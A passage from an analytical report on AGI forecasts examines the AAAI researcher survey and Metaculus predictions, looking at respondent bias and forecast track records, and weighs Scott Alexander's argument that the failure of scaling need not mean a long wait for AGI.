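The survey's question about how much symbolic AI is needed is even harder to interpret. An answer of 50% could refer to half of the code, half of the computation or half of the important ideas, and the 37% of respondents who chose exactly 50% may have meant "a lot of both" more than a precise share. AAAI also found that only 23.7% of those who answered on reasoning thought a process must use a formal system and solver to count as reasoning. Many of the people who wanted at least 50% symbolic techniques must therefore have had something looser than that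 in mind.

### Who answered, and how good their record is

The survey's respondents know the field, but they are not a random sample of experts. About 20% were students, 67% gave a university as their main affiliation, and 19% worked in corporate research. The 76% figure may come from far fewer than the 475 researchers TechSpot attributes it to. Just over 55% of respondents answered the questions on reasoning, and 36% answered those for the chapter *AI Perception vs. Reality*. The AGI questions probably had a similar response rate.

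Respondents also chose topics close to their own work. Of those who answered on reasoning, 79% said it was relevant to their research, so the group probably includes many specialists in symbolic reasoning. If the 61.8% is a share of this group, it represents about 160 people. By the same calculation, only about 50 people endorsed artificial evolution as a route to embodied AI.

Respondents' interests could bias their answers in either direction. AAAI notes that the leading models are too large and costly for universities to develop. This gives academics a reason to hope that ideas matter more than scale, while employees of companies that have bet on scaling have a reason to hope for the opposite. Many more academics than company researchers answered the survey.

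Francesca Rossi, who led the project, works at IBM, which is developing systems that combine quick pattern recognition with explicit rules. In an interview with IBM's own magazine (Brodsky, *Beyond big models*), she argues for combining neural networks with structured reasoning. Her job and views may have influenced which questions the survey included, but they don't discredit the answers.

The Metaculus forecasters are harder to assess, because anyone can join. The site also shows newcomers the community's forecast before they enter their own, so the 267 forecasts are not independent. Forecasters usually improve when they find out whether they were right, but nobody can settle this question until somebody builds an AGI.

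Neither group has an impressive record on related questions. A panel of experts wrote in AI100 (2021), a report from a long-running Stanford study of AI, that deep learning's recent dominance "may be coming to an end". They expected researchers to need a mixture of general and special-purpose methods. They may yet be right about the mixture, but deep learning became much more dominant over the next five years.

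Forecasters have had trouble with dates. Metaculus's expected date for AGI moved from mid-2057 to October 2031 within a single year, according to The Decoder. Leong (2023), in *Metaculus Predicts Weak AGI in 2 Years and AGI in 10*, recorded a forecast that a weaker form of AGI was a little over two years away, or around mid-2025. In July 2026, Metaculus listed August 2028 for the weaker form and October 2032 for the stronger one. These are mistakes about timing, which is harder to predict than the kind of system that will come first. But forecasters who moved a date by a quarter of a century in one year could also change their minds about deep learning.

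Both main sources also predate most of the results in this report. The survey came out in March 2025, a year before ARC-AGI-3 was released. Language models can now learn unfamiliar games, which removes one reason to doubt scaling, but they still can't judge open-ended research, which remains a reason to doubt it.

### Approaches without a number

Nobody seems to have published a probability that the first AGI will come from Gaussian processes, MCMC, program induction, LeCun's world models or learning from experience in Silver and Sutton's sense. Some advocates of alternative approaches, such as Vigoda and Clune, have made predictions in words, but converting those into percentages would require guessing.

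In the survey, 35% of a small group considered evolution promising for embodied AI. Cotra gave 10% weight to an evolution-based estimate of how much computation AGI would take. Neither number is the probability that evolution will succeed as an approach. A forecaster could use Cotra's estimate and still expect gradient descent to do all the training.

The Metaculus forecasts limit the probability that forecasters can consistently give to some approaches. The median forecaster left 5% for everything that isn't based on deep learning, and the mean forecast left about 15%. A Gaussian process with a fixed kernel shares that remainder with program learners that use no network and with any method that nobody has thought of yet. Its own share must therefore be smaller, but the forecasts don't show by how much.

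Most of the other approaches would probably count as deep learning, so the question has no such implication for them. These include networks trained by evolution strategies or sampled by MCMC, JEPAs, and agents that learn from their own experience. A forecaster who answered 95% may have been thinking of ordinary language models, but the forecast would be equally right if LeCun's JEPA approach succeeded instead.

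These questions also concern only the first AGI or its main ingredient. The probability that test-time search or a Gaussian process will be a component of the first AGI could be much higher.

### Whether a new approach means a long wait

Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, argued in 2026 that doubts about scaling don't imply that AGI will arrive late in the century, though people often take them that way. AI companies are mostly content to scale at the moment because scaling still works. If it stopped working, they could all start looking for a new paradigm at once, with far more money and talent than earlier searches had. If there is one to find, he expects them to find it.

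Kokotajlo's forecasts illustrate this view. He gives the current paradigm a 30–40% chance of petering out, yet Rodriguez, who interviewed him, summarises his forecast as an 80–90% chance of AGI within ten years. At the midpoints of these ranges, 35% and 85%, the cases in which the paradigm doesn't peter out can account for at most 65 of the 85 percentage points, even if AGI is certain to arrive within the decade in all of them. The other 20 points must come from the 35% of cases in which it does peter out. He would therefore have to put the chance of AGI within the decade at 57% or more in those cases.

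How reasonable that is depends on how many ideas are missing and how quickly money can produce them. Suppose insights as important as deep learning turn up at random, about once every ten years. The table shows the chance of finding enough within five years, at that rate and at three times that rate.

| Insights needed | One every ten years | Three every ten years |
|---|---|---|
| At least one | 39% | 78% |
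| At least three | 1% | 19% |

These rates are invented, but they show why it matters which of the LessWrong options is right. A large research effort could plausibly find one missing idea within a few years, but if several are missing, a long wait is likely even if the rate of discovery triples.

One objection to Alexander is that companies may already be searching for new ideas as hard as they can. They are in a race, and investors fund Safe Superintelligence and AMI Labs to try something different. Alexander could reply that these investments are small compared with what the industry spends on scaling. Companies may also have had little reason to pursue some ideas. For example, a model that keeps learning after release is less valuable to a company that replaces its model every few months, so the absence of such models is only weak evidence that they are hard to build.

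More money may also not solve the problem. If Sutskever is right that new ideas take little computation to test, the shortage is of good ideas, and companies can't increase the supply of those as easily as they can raise a budget. But many more people could then afford to test them.

Sceptics also compare AGI with technologies such as fusion power, whose advocates kept promising that it was nearly ready. Defenders answer that AI has made steady, measurable progress, while fusion's supporters had mostly hope. That is a fair reply about scaling, but it has little bearing on Alexander's argument, which is about a world where scaling has stopped working. The benchmark curves measure progress made with the methods that would have failed in that world.

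The argument also depends on continued funding. If scaling failed, investors might leave, as funders did in earlier "AI winters", and the search for a new approach would shrink just when it was needed. One LessWrong reader in 2020 gave a 70% chance of another winter before AGI. Companies now earn large revenues from existing models, which makes a complete collapse in funding less likely than in the past, but research into a replacement could still suffer.

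In *My AI Opinions*, Alexander lists fundamental limits to the paradigm among the things that could delay AGI. His argument works best against someone who concludes from "scaling won't be enough" that AGI is many decades away, and less well against someone like Byrnes, who names a specific missing ability, continual learning. But Byrnes's argument shows at most that today's models lack that ability, and it includes no estimate of how long it would take to invent.
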